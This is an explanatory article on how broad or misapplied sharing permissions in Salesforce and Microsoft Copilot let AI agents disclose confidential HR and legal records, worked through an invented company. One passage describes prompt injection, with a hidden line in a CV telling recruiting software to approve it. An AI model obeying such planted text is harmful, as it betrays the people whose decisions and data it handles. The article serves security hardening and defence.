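# How misconfigured sharing permissions let AI agents expose confidential records

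## How an AI agent comes to read confidential records

Companies keep most of their working records in a few large business systems, such as Salesforce for customers and sales, Microsoft 365 for email and documents, and ServiceNow for requests to IT and human resources. Each system has a sharing model, the settings that determine which users can see which records. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it search these systems, read what it finds and act on it. Each search runs under the permissions of some account. If those permissions are too broad, or belong to someone other than the person asking, the agent can show an employee a disciplinary note or a lawyer's memo that they should not see.

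Many employees could already open far more records than anyone intended before AI agents arrived, John (2026) reports in *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke*, but most didn't find the sensitive ones because searching would have taken hours. An agent does that search in seconds. Michael Bargury, chief technology officer of the security company Zenity, told John of "many cases" in which agents had revealed material information to employees who should not have had it. Zenity sells monitoring for agents and Bargury gave no count, so his remark is weak evidence of how often this happens. It could happen at many companies, though. According to Microsoft, more than 80% of Fortune 500 companies use agents made with low-code or no-code tools, which let people who are not programmers build software.

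### Three levels of permission

Salesforce's *Overview of Data Security* uses the example of a company that is hiring. The broadest permission it describes covers a whole type of record, such as positions, job applications or interviewers' reviews. An administrator can let interviewers view positions and applications without letting them edit or delete any. The administrator can also withhold a type altogether. Salesforce's *Data Access Concepts* points out that users then do not even know that such data exists.

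Permission to see a particular record is narrower than permission to use a type of record. An interviewer may have permission to use reviews but see only the ones she wrote. Permission to see a field, which is one box on a record, is narrower still. Interviewers and recruiters can open the same position record, but only recruiters and hiring managers can see the salary.

A user needs all three permissions to read a value, and an administrator can get one right and another wrong. Hiding the salary field, for example, doesn't change a setting that opens every interview review to the whole company. Permissions for individual records cause most of the difficulty, because a large company has too many records for anyone to decide about each one. Administrators write general rules instead. In Salesforce, for instance, these rules can only add access to a baseline.

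In *Agents That Know Too Much*, a survey of privacy in agents that work with data, Lahjouji and Colaco (2026) note that spreadsheets, logs and documents usually have no access rules of their own. An agent that can open such a file can therefore read all of it.

### From question to answer

John's article starts with a comic sketch in which a fictional employee called Brenda asks Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, for help with her first-quarter goals. Copilot finds a file named "Restructuring Final V3, Don't Share" and suggests that she plan around her job ending in February. Microsoft's description of how Copilot handles requests shows the steps hers would go through.

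When Brenda types a request, Copilot first searches the company's emails, chats and documents for relevant material, a step Microsoft calls grounding. An access check limits the search to what Brenda's account has permission to open. Suppose that someone once shared the restructuring folder with the whole company. A file in that folder passes the check. Copilot then adds text from the file to Brenda's request and sends the two together to the language model, which uses both to write an answer. Before showing her the answer, Copilot processes it further, with more searches and with what Microsoft lists as security, compliance and privacy reviews.

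Many agents search by meaning. Software converts documents and questions into lists of numbers, and the agent retrieves the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. Brenda asked about her goals for the first quarter, and a layoff plan that mentions her role and that quarter may well be a close match, even though she never asked about layoffs. Other agents translate the question into a database query and choose which tables to combine. Lahjouji and Colaco observe that the more autonomy an agent has, the more it retrieves that it doesn't include in its answer, and the less of this work people inspect.

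Sharing permissions apply between the search and the language model. Once a passage is in the prompt, whether it appears on the screen depends on the model's behaviour and any later filters. Lahjouji and Colaco list other places where information can leak besides the answer, including the query, the retrieved rows, the text an agent passes to other tools and the notes it writes to its own memory. Something an agent stores while working for one user can appear later in a conversation with another.

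### Whose access the check uses

In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that a system must check every request for access, and that this requires a foolproof way to identify the source of each request. When a person makes the request directly, a password is usually enough to identify them. When an agent requests a record for a person, the system can run the check under any of four identities.

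In the simplest arrangement, the agent works with the permissions of the user who asks. Copilot's search for Brenda works this way, and so do the agents that Salesforce customers provide for their own staff. According to Salesforce's *Secure Your Agentforce Custom Actions*, such an agent runs code as the person who submitted the prompt. If the sharing permissions are set correctly, that person learns nothing from the agent that they could not have looked up themselves.

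An agent can also have its own account. Salesforce's customer-facing service agents do, because a member of the public in a chat window usually has no account for the system to check. The agent's account must have access to every customer's orders, so permissions alone cannot keep one customer from reading another's. The person who writes the agent's actions has to make them establish who the customer is and return only that customer's records. If the customer logs in to the company's site, the agent can take on the customer's own permissions instead, provided the right setting is on, according to Salesforce's *Best practices for building Agentforce Apex actions* (2025).

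The third identity belongs to the agent's builder. In Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for making agents, a builder can connect an agent to another service with a personal login, which the agent then uses for everyone who talks to it. Microsoft warns that a user might then retrieve information that only the builder's account may see. According to Microsoft's *Copilot Studio agent security* (2026), many such cases occur because a builder uses a personal login for convenience while testing, then publishes the agent without changing it. The option also has a practical purpose, because an agent that runs on a schedule, with nobody present to sign in, fails if it may use only the asking user's login.

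The last way is through system context, a mode in which code runs without some or all of the user's access limits. Apex, Salesforce's programming language, long ran in this mode by default. Salesforce's *Enforcing Object and Field Permissions* describes the mode as ignoring the user's permissions on types of record and on fields, though it can still apply the rules about particular records, depending on how the programmer declared the code. According to Salesforce's *Apex Security and Sharing Model*, the default changed with version 67.0 of Salesforce's programming interface, and newer code applies the user's limits unless the programmer overrides them. Code on version 66.0 or earlier keeps the old default.

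One conversation can involve several of these identities, since an agent may search as the user asking the question and then call a tool that runs as its builder. Permission to use the agent is separate from these identities. In ServiceNow, an access control list, which states who may open or use a given thing, determines who can start an agent. According to ServiceNow's *ACLs, role masking, and user identities in AI Agent Studio*, the list does not affect what the agent does once it is running, which depends on the identity it runs under.

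### The confused deputy and least privilege

Security engineers call a program a confused deputy when someone gets it to use its legitimate access on their behalf, though they lack that access themselves. The term comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, which describes a compiler (a program that translates code into runnable form) at the computing company Tymshare. The compiler kept usage statistics in a protected directory, so the staff gave it permission to write there. It also let any user name a file to receive its debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. Because the compiler had permission, the operating system let it write to the file, and the company lost its billing records.

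Hardy concluded that the compiler held two authorities, its own and the user's, and had no way to specify which one applied to which file. The code had been correct until somebody widened the compiler's permissions.

An agent that uses its builder's login poses much the same problem, except that the damage comes from reading files. For example, a junior employee might ask why a colleague is away, and the agent might search a folder that its builder can open and mention a medical note in its reply. This can happen without anyone intending harm. Unlike Tymshare's user, who had to know the name of the billing file, the employee doesn't need to know which file to ask for, because the agent finds it by searching.

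The usual precaution is least privilege, which Saltzer and Schroeder define as giving every program and user only the privileges the job requires, as in the military's need-to-know rule. Current agents fit this principle badly. *AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026), a proposal for finer controls, describes their access as all or nothing. A user who wants an agent to add one event to a calendar has to give it the whole calendar, including existing appointments. Limiting the agent to the permissions of the user who asks helps only partly. An HR manager's account has all the access the manager's job requires, but rewording a job advertisement requires almost none of it. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026), in advice written with foreign partner agencies, told organisations to enforce strict privilege controls on agents and limit them to low-risk tasks, which would seem to exclude searching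 personnel files.

### The records at stake

HR notes cover discipline, health, pay and planned dismissals. Legal files cover internal investigations, settlements and privileged advice, which is confidential advice from a company's lawyers that a court will not ordinarily force the company to disclose. The law protects many of these records, but the settings in the business system still determine who can open them.

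Permission settings protect confidential records poorly, partly because so much of the material is free text. A field permission can hide a salary field but not a sentence about the same salary in meeting notes, which an agent can read just as easily.

Records that people share for other reasons can also contain confidential information. The notes on a customer's account, which the whole sales team needs, may include a complaint about a salesman. Half a century ago, Saltzer and Schroeder gave the example of a warehouse's stock reports, which show how well its manager is doing the job. A company might restrict those reports, even internally, to people with a legitimate reason to judge the manager's work, but few administrators would think to treat an inventory report as a personnel record.

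Many systems also let managers see whatever the people below them can see. This makes sense for sales figures, but not for some confidential records. If an HR officer is investigating a complaint against a director, the director must not read the file, and a payroll clerk properly sees figures that most executives do not. Salesforce advises customers that the role hierarchy need not match the organisation chart, and that each role should represent a level of data access. That is sensible advice, but it is hard to apply to investigation files, because only a few named people should read each one and those people change with every case.

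### Three causes of exposure

Sometimes the access rules are too broad. With Brenda's file, for example, the system correctly checks her access against a setting that lets everyone in. John points to sites that companies share with all staff, public links, and group memberships that nobody has reviewed in years.

In other cases, the rules are correct but the system does not apply them. This happens when an agent uses its builder's login to answer someone whom the record's settings exclude, because the system checks the builder's access instead of that person's. Software faults can also cause this. In February 2026, Microsoft acknowledged that an error had let Copilot Chat summarise emails labelled confidential, despite customers' data loss prevention policies, which are meant to block such use of sensitive content. The emails were in users' own Sent Items and Drafts folders, so the error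 did not in itself expose anyone's mail to other users.

Better enforcement helps when a system ignores its permission rules, but not when the rules themselves are wrong. Sharma and Grossman acknowledge this limit in their own framework, which guarantees only that an agent stays within the permissions it receives. If the person who sets those permissions omits a restriction, the framework cannot add it.

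An attacker can also steer the agent, usually through prompt injection, which means planting text in material the agent will read so that the agent treats it as an instruction. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's software to approve it. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies and doubts that anyone will ever fully prevent such attacks, because a model has no built-in distinction between instructions and data. Such an attack can succeed even when a company has set its permissions correctly, since the agent may be reading only what its user is entitled to read.

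The cases that follow involve permission rules that are too broad or are not applied. They include attacks that depend on one of these faults, as attacks fairly often do. David C says the worst outcome of a prompt injection is whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools, and each unnecessary permission adds to what the attacker could do.

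## Salesforce: sharing rules that are too wide

An employee agent in Agentforce, Salesforce's agent product, works with the permissions of the person asking. Salesforce applies the same limit to outside agents that connect through a newer service called Headless 360.

Salesforce's *Get Started with Agentforce for Employees* concludes from this that an employee agent "won't violate security and trust boundaries". That is true of the boundaries a company has actually set. Those boundaries depend on about ten kinds of setting, nearly all of which grant access rather than remove it.

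### The baseline and its exceptions

Salesforce calls a type of record an object. Standard objects come with the product and include accounts, contacts and cases (requests or problems that someone has to resolve). Customers build custom objects for everything else. Some of the settings that protect confidential records work only on custom objects.

Profiles and permission sets control access to objects and fields. Each user has one profile and can have many permission sets, which can add to what the profile allows, according to Salesforce's *Tips and Hints for Sharing Data*. A recent permission called View All Fields covers every field on an object, including fields added later. Salesforce's *Discover What’s New with Access Control for Winter '26* recommends it as a way to reduce maintenance, which it probably does. But on an object that holds HR notes, it would also reveal a new "reason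 for leaving" field as soon as somebody added it.

Each record has an owner, which can be a user or a queue (a shared list from which a team takes work). Owners can do whatever their object permissions allow. The organisation-wide default sets the minimum access for everyone else. If the default is Private, users start with no access to one another's records. If it is Public Read Only, everyone with read permission for the object can read all of its records. In its guide for architects, Salesforce tells customers to restrict access with these defaults and then open it selectively.

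Sharing rules create many of the exceptions. Salesforce's *Define Sharing Rules* explains that each rule specifies which records to share, with whom and with what kind of access. An owner-based rule selects records by who owns them, such as every case that belongs to the service team. A criteria-based rule selects them by field values, regardless of owner. An administrator who shares every record marked "Sales" may be thinking of records that the sales team created, but the rule will also share an HR officer's note about a salesman if it is stored in the same object and marked "Sales".

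According to Salesforce, an object can have up to 300 sharing rules, including up to 50 criteria-based or guest rules. A guest rule opens every matching record to people who have not logged in.

Owners can also share individual records, either manually or by adding colleagues to the team on an account, a sales opportunity or a case. A manual share ends when the record changes owner. Developers can write code that shares records, and those shares remain after a change of owner, according to Salesforce's *Understanding Sharing*.

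Salesforce grants some access automatically through what it calls implicit sharing. Salesforce's *Implicit Sharing* describes how a user who can see a case can also read the account it belongs to. An account's owner may also be able to see its cases, depending on a setting for the owner's role, and a sharing rule for accounts can cover their cases too. A lawyer who links a dispute to a customer's account may therefore be showing it to the salesman who handles that customer. Custom objects have no implicit sharing.

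When several of these settings apply to the same user, the most permissive one determines their access. Salesforce's *Mastering Your Org’s Sharing Configuration with Setup with Agentforce* describes a stack of layers that can each add access but never remove it.

### Managers and groups

The role hierarchy gives managers the access that people below them have, both to records those people own and to records that others have shared with them. It doesn't give peers in the same role access to one another's records. For a custom object, an administrator can stop this inheritance by clearing the "Grant Access Using Hierarchies" checkbox, which is ticked by default. Administrators can't do this for standard objects, such as cases. If an employee files a complaint about her manager as a case and owns that case, the manager can open it even when the default for cases is Private.

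Access also changes when people change jobs. According to Salesforce's *Group Membership Operations and Sharing Recalculation*, managers above a user's old role lose access to the records that user owns, and managers above the new role gain it. If an HR officer transfers to sales operations and still owns her old notes, the sales managers above her could see them.

Sharing rules often grant access to a public group, which can contain users, roles and other groups. Belonging to a group gives no access until somebody shares records with it. But when one group is nested inside another, its members also get whatever access the outer group gets. Someone who adds a contractor to a project group may not know that the project group is inside another group that can read legal files. Salesforce advises against nesting more than five levels deep, mainly for performance reasons, but even five levels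 are hard for a person to trace.

An administrator can also share records with a role and its subordinates, so sharing with "Sales Director" can also give the newest sales representative access. Until recently, this option could also give access to outside users of a company's customer or partner websites. Salesforce has since replaced it with "Roles and Internal Subordinates", which excludes those users but still includes every employee below the chosen role.

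Each public group has its own hierarchy checkbox, according to Salesforce's *Group*. If the box is ticked, managers of the group's members also get access to records shared with the group. To limit a record to a short list of people, an administrator has to consider the managers of the record's owner and of everyone on the list.

Salesforce says that "group membership is often where sharing goes stale" because people move on and nobody removes them. It suggests monthly sharing reviews for large companies with frequent team changes, and perhaps reviews every six months for small ones. In one example in the architects' guide, however, a sales manager needs records from a second region, and Salesforce accepts a rule that gives more access than necessary, on the grounds that a manager is a trusted individual. That may be reasonable for sales figures, but it is riskier when the extra records include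 confidential ones and the manager has an agent that searches every record the rule makes available.

### "View All" and restriction rules

Ordinary read permission works within the sharing settings. "View All" overrides them and lets a user see every record of one object. "View All Data" does the same for every object, and the two "Modify All" permissions add the power to edit and delete. According to Salesforce's *Comparing Security Models*, these permissions are meant for people who administer data, for example by removing duplicates or transferring records in bulk. They also let users report on all records, which makes them tempting for analysts. A writer for Salesforce Ben, a site for Salesforce administrators, treats "View All" and "Modify All" as a last resort.

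Unlike the other layers, which only add access, restriction rules remove it. A restriction rule limits users to the records that meet a condition, even if they could otherwise read more. In an example from Salesforce's engineers, users in the United States can access only the tasks they created, whatever the other settings allow. The rule applies to on-screen lists, searches and database queries, so it also limits an agent that searches as the user.

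Restriction rules have several gaps. According to Salesforce's *Restriction Rules Developer Guide* (2026), they work on custom and external objects but on only a few standard ones, such as contracts, quotes and tasks. Cases are not among them. If two rules apply to the same user on the same object, Salesforce observes only one and does not warn the administrator about the conflict.

Restriction rules have other gaps. According to Salesforce's *Considerations*, users with the "View All", "Modify All", "View All Data" or "Modify All Data" permission see records regardless of any restriction rule. Code that runs in system mode also bypasses the rules, and Salesforce does not guarantee that they work in Salesforce Classic, the older interface. A rule on one object does not apply to its child records, so a restriction on contracts does not cover the notes attached to them. The names of records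 that a user could previously open can also remain visible as shortcuts in the search box. Clicking one produces an error, but a name like "Final warning, D. Novak" already discloses most of the sensitive information.

### The sharing model as a formula

Let U be a user, R a record and T the object that R belongs to. The settings combine as follows:

```
CanSee(U, R)  = Read(U, T) AND
                [ ViewAll(U, T) OR
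                  ( Granted(U, R) AND PassesFilter(U, R) ) ]

Granted(U, R) = Default(T) OR Owns(U, R) OR Shared(U, R)
                OR Implicit(U, R) OR Inherits(U, R)
```

Read is the object permission. ViewAll is true if U holds any of the four permissions that override sharing. PassesFilter is true if no restriction rule applies to U, or if R meets the condition of the rule that applies.

In the second line, Default is true if the organisation-wide default lets everyone read the object's records. Owns is true if U owns R or belongs to a queue that owns it. Shared is true if a sharing rule, a manual share, a team or a share made by code gives access to U or to a group that contains U. Inherits is true if someone below U in the role hierarchy owns R or has a share of it, and no hierarchy checkbox blocks the inheritance. To read a field, U also needs permission for that field. The formula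 describes a user's own access, and code running in system context can skip some of these checks.

The terms of Granted are joined by OR, so any one true term gives a user access. Setting the default to Private makes one term false, but the administrator still has to check the other four. Without a restriction rule, the administrator must make ViewAll and all five terms false to keep a user with read permission from seeing a record. For a confidential record, the administrator must do this for every employee who should not see it.

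### Two confidential records at an invented company

The company in this example and all its numbers are invented. It has 400 Salesforce users. It stores HR notes in a custom object, and both legal matters and support requests as standard cases. All 400 users have read permission for both objects, because employees report absences as HR notes and computer faults as cases. The default sharing setting for both objects is Private. Hierarchy inheritance is on, there are no restriction rules, and two administrators have "View All Data".

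One HR note records a final written warning to Dana, a sales representative. Six people can see it: the HR officer who owns it, the three people above her in the role hierarchy (the HR director, the chief operating officer and the chief executive), and the two administrators.

One of the legal matters is an investigation into the finance director's expenses. The lawyer who owns the case reports to the head of legal, who reports to the finance director, who reports to the chief executive. The case isn't linked to a customer's account, so nobody gains access through implicit sharing. Six people can see this record too, including the finance director.

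Suppose the company has not yet written any sharing rules and introduces an employee agent that can search both objects. Marek, another sales representative, asks it whether Dana can cover his accounts next month. The agent finds nothing about the warning, because Marek cannot open the note. When the finance director asks what he should prepare for before the next board meeting, the agent can tell him about the investigation.

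Next, the sales managers ask to see absences so that they can arrange cover. An administrator writes a criteria-based rule that shares every HR note whose department is Sales, including Dana's warning, with a public group called Sales Leadership. The group contains the sales director role and its internal subordinates, 85 people in all, including Dana and Marek. It also contains a second group, left over from a product launch, with 20 people from marketing and finance. Their managers, the marketing director and the finance director, inherit access because the group's hierarchy box is ticked. The rule adds 107 people, so 113 can now see the warning.

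Another criteria-based rule shares high-priority cases with the support manager and everyone below that role, 45 people in all. The lawyer had marked the investigation as high priority, so the rule shares it with them. The support manager reports to the chief operating officer, who also inherits access, so the number of people who can see the case rises from 6 to 52.

When Marek asks his question again, the agent's search finds the warning, and the agent can reply that Dana may be unavailable because she is on a final written warning. The agent has applied every access rule correctly. Marek could have opened the note himself, but he would have had to think to search the HR notes. Similarly, a support worker who asks for urgent open cases can get a list that includes the investigation into the finance director.

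A planning team of 40 then needs figures on absences and support requests. None of them could previously see the warning or the investigation. An administrator adds "View All" for both objects to the team's permission set, which raises the number of people who can see the warning to 153 and the investigation to 92. The planners' manager gains no access from this change, because the hierarchy passes on access from ownership and shares but not from object permissions. When Ines, one of the planners, asks the agent why the forecast for Dana's territory has fallen, the agent can now use the warning in its answer.

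The administrator would have trouble finding these 153 people from the note's list of shares. Salesforce stores most shares in a table with a reason for each, but it works out access through the role hierarchy when a user tries to open the record. The table would have one entry for the HR officer, as owner, and another for the Sales Leadership group. It would not show the managers who inherit access or the holders of "View All". To find everyone, the administrator would also have to check group membership, the role hierarchy and permissions. Salesforce now offers an AI assistant for this task too.

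### Repairing the settings

A restriction rule only partly fixes the exposure of the HR notes. Salesforce says conditions in these rules can test only whether one value equals another, so the administrator adds an "HR staff" checkbox to each user's record and ticks it for the HR officer and the HR director. For everyone else, the rule shows only notes whose type is Absence. This cuts the number of people who can see Dana's warning from 153 to 44: the two HR staff, the 40 planners and the two administrators. Marek's agent can no longer find the note, but Ines's still can, because her "View All" permission overrides the rule.

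Repairing the access itself is better. Without the restriction rule, the administrator starts again from 153 and removes "View All" from the planners. New sharing rules give the planners the only records they needed, absence notes and support requests. This brings the totals back to 113 for the warning and 52 for the investigation.

The administrator then removes the old launch group from Sales Leadership. Its 20 members and their two directors lose access to the warning, leaving 91 people with access. Next, the administrator replaces the sales director's role and its subordinates with five named sales managers, which reduces the number to 12: the original six, the five managers and the sales director, who still inherits access from them. Finally, the administrator changes the rule's condition to cover only absence notes from the sales department, and the number falls to 6.

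Changing the condition first would have cut the number in the warning from 113 to 6 in one step. But all 105 members of the group could still have read the sales team's absence notes, some of which presumably mention illness. For the investigation, the administrator can get back to 6 with one change, by limiting the support rule to support requests.

Both records are now as private as they were at the start, and the finance director can still ask the agent about the investigation. However, people higher in the role hierarchy still inherit access. For the HR notes, the administrator clears the "Grant Access Using Hierarchies" checkbox on the custom object and shares disciplinary notes with a group containing the HR officer and the HR director. The same checkbox is also clear on the group, so the chief operating officer and the chief executive lose access. Only the HR officer, the HR director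 and the two administrators can now see Dana's warning.

The checkbox applies to the whole object, so managers elsewhere in the company can no longer see their own staff's absence notes through the hierarchy. The company has to write sharing rules for them or, probably more simply, move disciplinary notes to a separate custom object.

The legal matter is harder to fix because cases have no such checkbox and restriction rules do not cover them. Since the Summer '26 release, queues have had a hierarchy setting, which Salesforce's *Queue* lists as available for cases. Marshall (2026) explains in *Top 11 Salesforce Summer ‘26 Features for Admins* that the setting can confine a queue's records to its members. It is off for new queues but on for those that existed before the release. If an administrator puts the investigation in an old legal queue without turning the setting off, the finance director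 will still have access to it.

Suppose the administrator creates a new queue for the lawyer and the head of legal and makes that queue the owner of the case. Four people can then see the investigation, again including the administrators. The finance director can no longer see it, and neither can the agent when it works for him.

| Stage | Users who can see the HR note | Users who can see the legal matter | Agent can tell Marek about the warning | Agent can tell Ines about the warning | Agent can tell the finance director about the investigation |
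|---|---:|---:|---|---|---|
| Private defaults | 6 | 6 | No | No | Yes |
| One criteria-based rule on each object | 113 | 52 | Yes | No | Yes |
| "View All" for the planners | 153 | 92 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "View All" removed | 113 | 52 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Group and rules corrected | 6 | 6 | No | No | Yes |
| Inheritance stopped | 4 | 4 | No | No | No |

The queue protects the case only while the queue owns it. Team members normally take ownership of the cases they work on. If the lawyer does, inheritance resumes and the finance director can see the investigation again. A custom object for legal matters would be more dependable. The company could switch off inheritance for it and apply restriction rules, and linking a matter to a customer's account would not grant access to the matter through implicit sharing. However, the legal team would have to rebuild or give up any features it uses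 in Salesforce's case software.

The two administrators can see both records at every stage, and an agent working for either of them could disclose the warning or the investigation. Restriction rules can't prevent this while they hold "View All Data". Salesforce says that "View All" on particular objects is often preferable, and that could be enough for an administrator who only maintains customer accounts. Someone has to be able to repair the HR and legal records, but the company can limit that access to a few people it chooses.

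## Salesforce: agent actions that skip the asker's access limits

The repairs to Dana's disciplinary note work because the employee agent searches with the permissions of whoever is asking. An agent can also read records through an action, a task built for it in advance, such as looking up an order or checking who is on leave. Many actions run either Apex code or a flow, an automation that an administrator assembles from ready-made steps. An action's results depend on which account runs it and how many of that account's access limits apply. If the builder gets either wrong, the action can show Marek the note even when every sharing setting is correct.

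### The account behind each action

An employee agent's actions run as the person asking, while a service agent's actions run as the agent's own account, which Salesforce calls the agent user.

Employees using the Salesforce app have already logged in, so the system can apply their permissions. Slack accounts are separate, and Salesforce (2025) explains in a guide to employee agents that an administrator links each one to a Salesforce account, either automatically by email address or single sign-on name, or by hand. A mistaken link would presumably let one employee ask questions with another's access. In a Slack channel, the agent replies in the thread as well as by direct message, so colleagues who can't open a record can still read any details from it that the thread reply includes.

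On a public website, the action has to identify the customer from a source other than the running user. If the site requires a login, the action can take the customer's account and contact IDs from the login session, according to Salesforce's *Best Practices for Building Secure Agentforce Service Agents*. A company's own app can pass an identifier confirmed at login, such as an email address. On Apple Messages for Business and similar services, the builder can use the service's identifiers or add a login through a provider such as Google. Unless the company sets the agent to use a logged-in customer's permissions, the action still runs as the agent user, and the builder has to write the access limits.

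A new agent user has very little access, and the builder adds what the agent needs. In a tutorial about a fictional company, Makana Medical Devices, Salesforce (2025) gives the agent user the CEO role, at the top of the role hierarchy, and "View All" on cases and contacts. The tutorial tells readers to follow least privilege with their own agents. At a company that stores legal matters as cases, an agent user with these permissions could read the investigation into the finance director. Moving the case to a private queue would not prevent this, because "View All" overrides sharing.

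Salesforce rules out one login method for outside agents that connect to its systems, because the method would run every call under a single identity and lose each user's permissions and the audit trail. A service agent on a public site has the same drawback, but most of its visitors have no user permissions to preserve.

### System context in flows and Apex

Salesforce's *Grant Flow Permissions and Context* defines three contexts in which a flow can run. In user context, the flow can read only what the running user can read. In system context with sharing, it ignores the user's permissions on objects and fields but still applies the sharing settings for records. In system context without sharing, it ignores both the permissions and the sharing settings.

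Suppose the invented company adds an action to its employee agent to help staff arrange cover. The action takes a colleague's name, searches the HR notes and returns what it finds. The administrator has repaired the sharing settings, so only four people can open Dana's warning. Marek can open his own absence note, but field permissions hide the HR officer's comment on it. He asks the agent about Dana and about himself.

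| Context of the action | Agent can show Marek Dana's warning | Agent can show Marek the hidden comment on his own note |
|---|---|---|
| User context | No | No |
| System context with sharing | No | Yes |
| System context without sharing | Yes | Yes |

The administrator's repairs make no difference in the last row. Marek couldn't have found the warning by searching the HR notes himself.

Builders have good reasons to use system context. Salesforce gives the example of a flow that checks for open sales opportunities whenever a case changes, so support staff don't need access to opportunities. Salesforce's *Security Considerations for Flow Design* gives another example, a search for duplicate leads before a user adds a new one. System context also prevents permission errors, so it is tempting to use when an agent keeps failing.

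These flows are fairly safe if they use the records internally and return only a result. But an agent action passes its output to a language model, which may repeat any of it. Salesforce recommends running the main flow in user mode and moving the privileged step into a separate subflow. In the cover action, that subflow could return only "available" or "unavailable", so Marek would learn whether Dana can help but not why she is unavailable.

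Salesforce's documentation gives two different defaults for the flows that agents use. Salesforce tells architects to build agent actions only with autolaunched flows, which run without showing the user a screen. *Grant Flow Permissions and Context* says an autolaunched flow inherits the context of whatever started it, or runs in user context if a user started it. *Security Considerations for Flow Design* gives system mode without sharing as the default for every flow that does not start from the user interface. The cover action might well be safe by default under the first rule, but it would show Marek the warning under the second. Builders would do better to assume the second rule, because the first comes from a training lesson that Salesforce describes as simplified. Salesforce recommends setting the context explicitly.

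Even an explicit setting may not apply if Apex code starts the flow. Salesforce's *Your Guide to Determining the Flow Running User and Its Execution Context*, from 2022, states that such a flow always runs without sharing, whatever its setting. Current guidance is that the flow inherits the Apex code's context and typically runs in system mode. A builder has to check both the code and the flow.

The defaults for Apex are clearer, because code on version 67.0 applies the user's limits unless the programmer overrides them. According to Salesforce's *Summer ’26 Release Architect Highlights*, those limits include sharing, which most classes (units of Apex code) without a sharing declaration used to ignore. Salesforce Ben gives the example of a query for three fields on customer accounts, including one field the user may not have permission to read. The same line of code ignores that permission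 under version 66 (system mode) but enforces it under version 67 (user mode), so it can return different results.

Triggers, pieces of Apex that run when a record changes, are an exception and always run in system mode. Salesforce warns that tests written under the old defaults don't guarantee correct behaviour under the new ones, and recommends adding tests that run as users with restricted access. A tester could check the cover action the same way, by logging in with Marek's permissions and asking about Dana.

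The new defaults offer less protection with service agents, which run under their own accounts. If an agent's account has "View All" on cases, code in user mode can still return every case.

### Salesforce's order-lookup example

A service agent's action therefore needs a limit based on the customer's identity. Salesforce illustrates this with an online shop whose agent answers questions about orders. Each customer has a contact record, and each order record contains an order number and the ID of the contact who placed the order.

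*Secure Service Agents with Customer Verification* (Ozil, 2025) describes ready-made actions that the agent first uses to verify the customer. The agent asks for a username or email address, and one action emails the customer a code to type into the chat. Another action checks the code, confirms that the person is a known customer and stores their ID in a variable called VerifiedCustomerId. If the builder has set this variable to take its value only from the verification action, the customer can't change it by typing something else.

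When the customer asks about an order, the lookup action receives the variable and the order number the customer typed. Its flow finds the contact whose ID matches the variable, and returns an error if the variable is empty or matches no contact. The flow then retrieves that contact's orders and looks for the order number among them.

Suppose Priya, an invented customer, verifies herself and asks about order 1042, which belongs to Tom. The flow searches Priya's orders, finds no order 1042 and returns nothing. The result is different if the builder lets Priya supply an ID:

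```
Search limited to the verified customer
  orders where ContactId = VerifiedCustomerId
           and OrderNumber = 1042               ->  nothing

Priya supplies the ID of an order record
  orders where Id = (the ID she typed)          ->  Tom's order

Priya supplies the ID of a contact record
  orders where ContactId = (the ID she typed)   ->  all of Tom's orders
```

Priya passes verification in all three cases, but the last two searches don't use the result. Salesforce's permission check doesn't stop them either, because the agent user is allowed to read every order. This makes the agent a confused deputy, like Tymshare's compiler. An agent that answered former employees' questions about their final pay could disclose another person's pay in the same way.

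Record IDs are hard to guess, but they aren't secret, since they appear in the web addresses of Salesforce pages. Order numbers often run in sequence, so an action that searched all orders by number alone would let Priya try the numbers next to hers.

Salesforce does not allow custom actions to accept record IDs, object names or field names from users. The builder must turn off the "Collect data from user" setting for those inputs, and must also connect the input for the customer's identity to the VerifiedCustomerId variable.

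Salesforce's own examples don't always follow this pattern. Its guide for architects describes a refund agent that retrieves an order using an ID from the user, checks whether the order qualifies for a refund, sends the payment and updates the case. None of these steps, as described, checks that the order belongs to the person asking. The example is about running steps in sequence, and a real system could add the check. In the same guide, Salesforce tells builders to validate the type, format and range of every input, but Tom's order ID would pass those tests because it is a valid ID.

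The Makana tutorial temporarily removes verification to make the agent easier to build and test. Salesforce replaces three case actions that check the customer's identity with versions that don't, and removes a filter that blocks the whole topic for unverified users. A form asks visitors for an email address before the chat, and a flow finds the matching contact. If a company left its agent like this, anyone who typed Tom's address could ask for Tom's cases. Salesforce calls verification a best practice and suggests adding it back after finishing the guide, which comes after the chapter on putting the agent on a website.

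Some builders may rely on instructions to the model instead. The script for one of Salesforce's sample service agents includes an instruction never to ask for record IDs, but a customer can still offer one. In *How to Secure Agentforce*, Kovala argues that even variables and filters depend on the agent's unpredictable reasoning, and recommends putting critical checks inside the flow or the Apex code. Ozil is more confident in filters and uses one to block unverified visitors from a fictional resort's booking actions. The order lookup is sound whichever of them is right, because its flow checks the variable again before retrieving anything.

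### Guest access on public sites

Visitors who browse a Salesforce-hosted site without logging in share one guest profile, which Salesforce restricts more tightly than an employee's account. Default record access for guests is always Private, and guests cannot join public groups, receive manual shares or hold the "View All" permission. They can only read records, unless code running in system mode makes changes for them.

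An administrator can open records to guests only through a guest sharing rule, which shares every record that matches its criteria. Salesforce's *Sharing Rule Types* gives the example of a rule that lets all visitors read product reviews. Suppose the invented company wants to publish known faults, so it lets guests read cases and shares every case whose status is "Confirmed". If the lawyer confirms the allegations about the finance director's expenses and changes the case's status to "Confirmed", the rule opens the investigation to anyone on the internet.

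An agent on the same site runs as the agent user and does not follow these guest rules, so it may be able to return records that guests cannot open. Verification in the chat does not protect a record that a guest rule has opened, because a visitor can request it directly from the site. The company has to check both the agent user's access and the guest settings.

Some visitors, such as a person who reports misconduct anonymously, have no contact record to verify. Salesforce's *Custom Access Control Model Examples* includes code that gives guests who submit a case an encrypted string in place of the record ID. When a guest later enters the string, the code decrypts it and retrieves the case. The string prevents guests from trying other record IDs, but anyone who obtains it can read the case. For updates, Salesforce's *Unauthenticated Guest User Guidelines* also recommends checking details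 of the record, such as who created it. The string alone wouldn't satisfy Salesforce's rules for a service agent, which require a verified identity.

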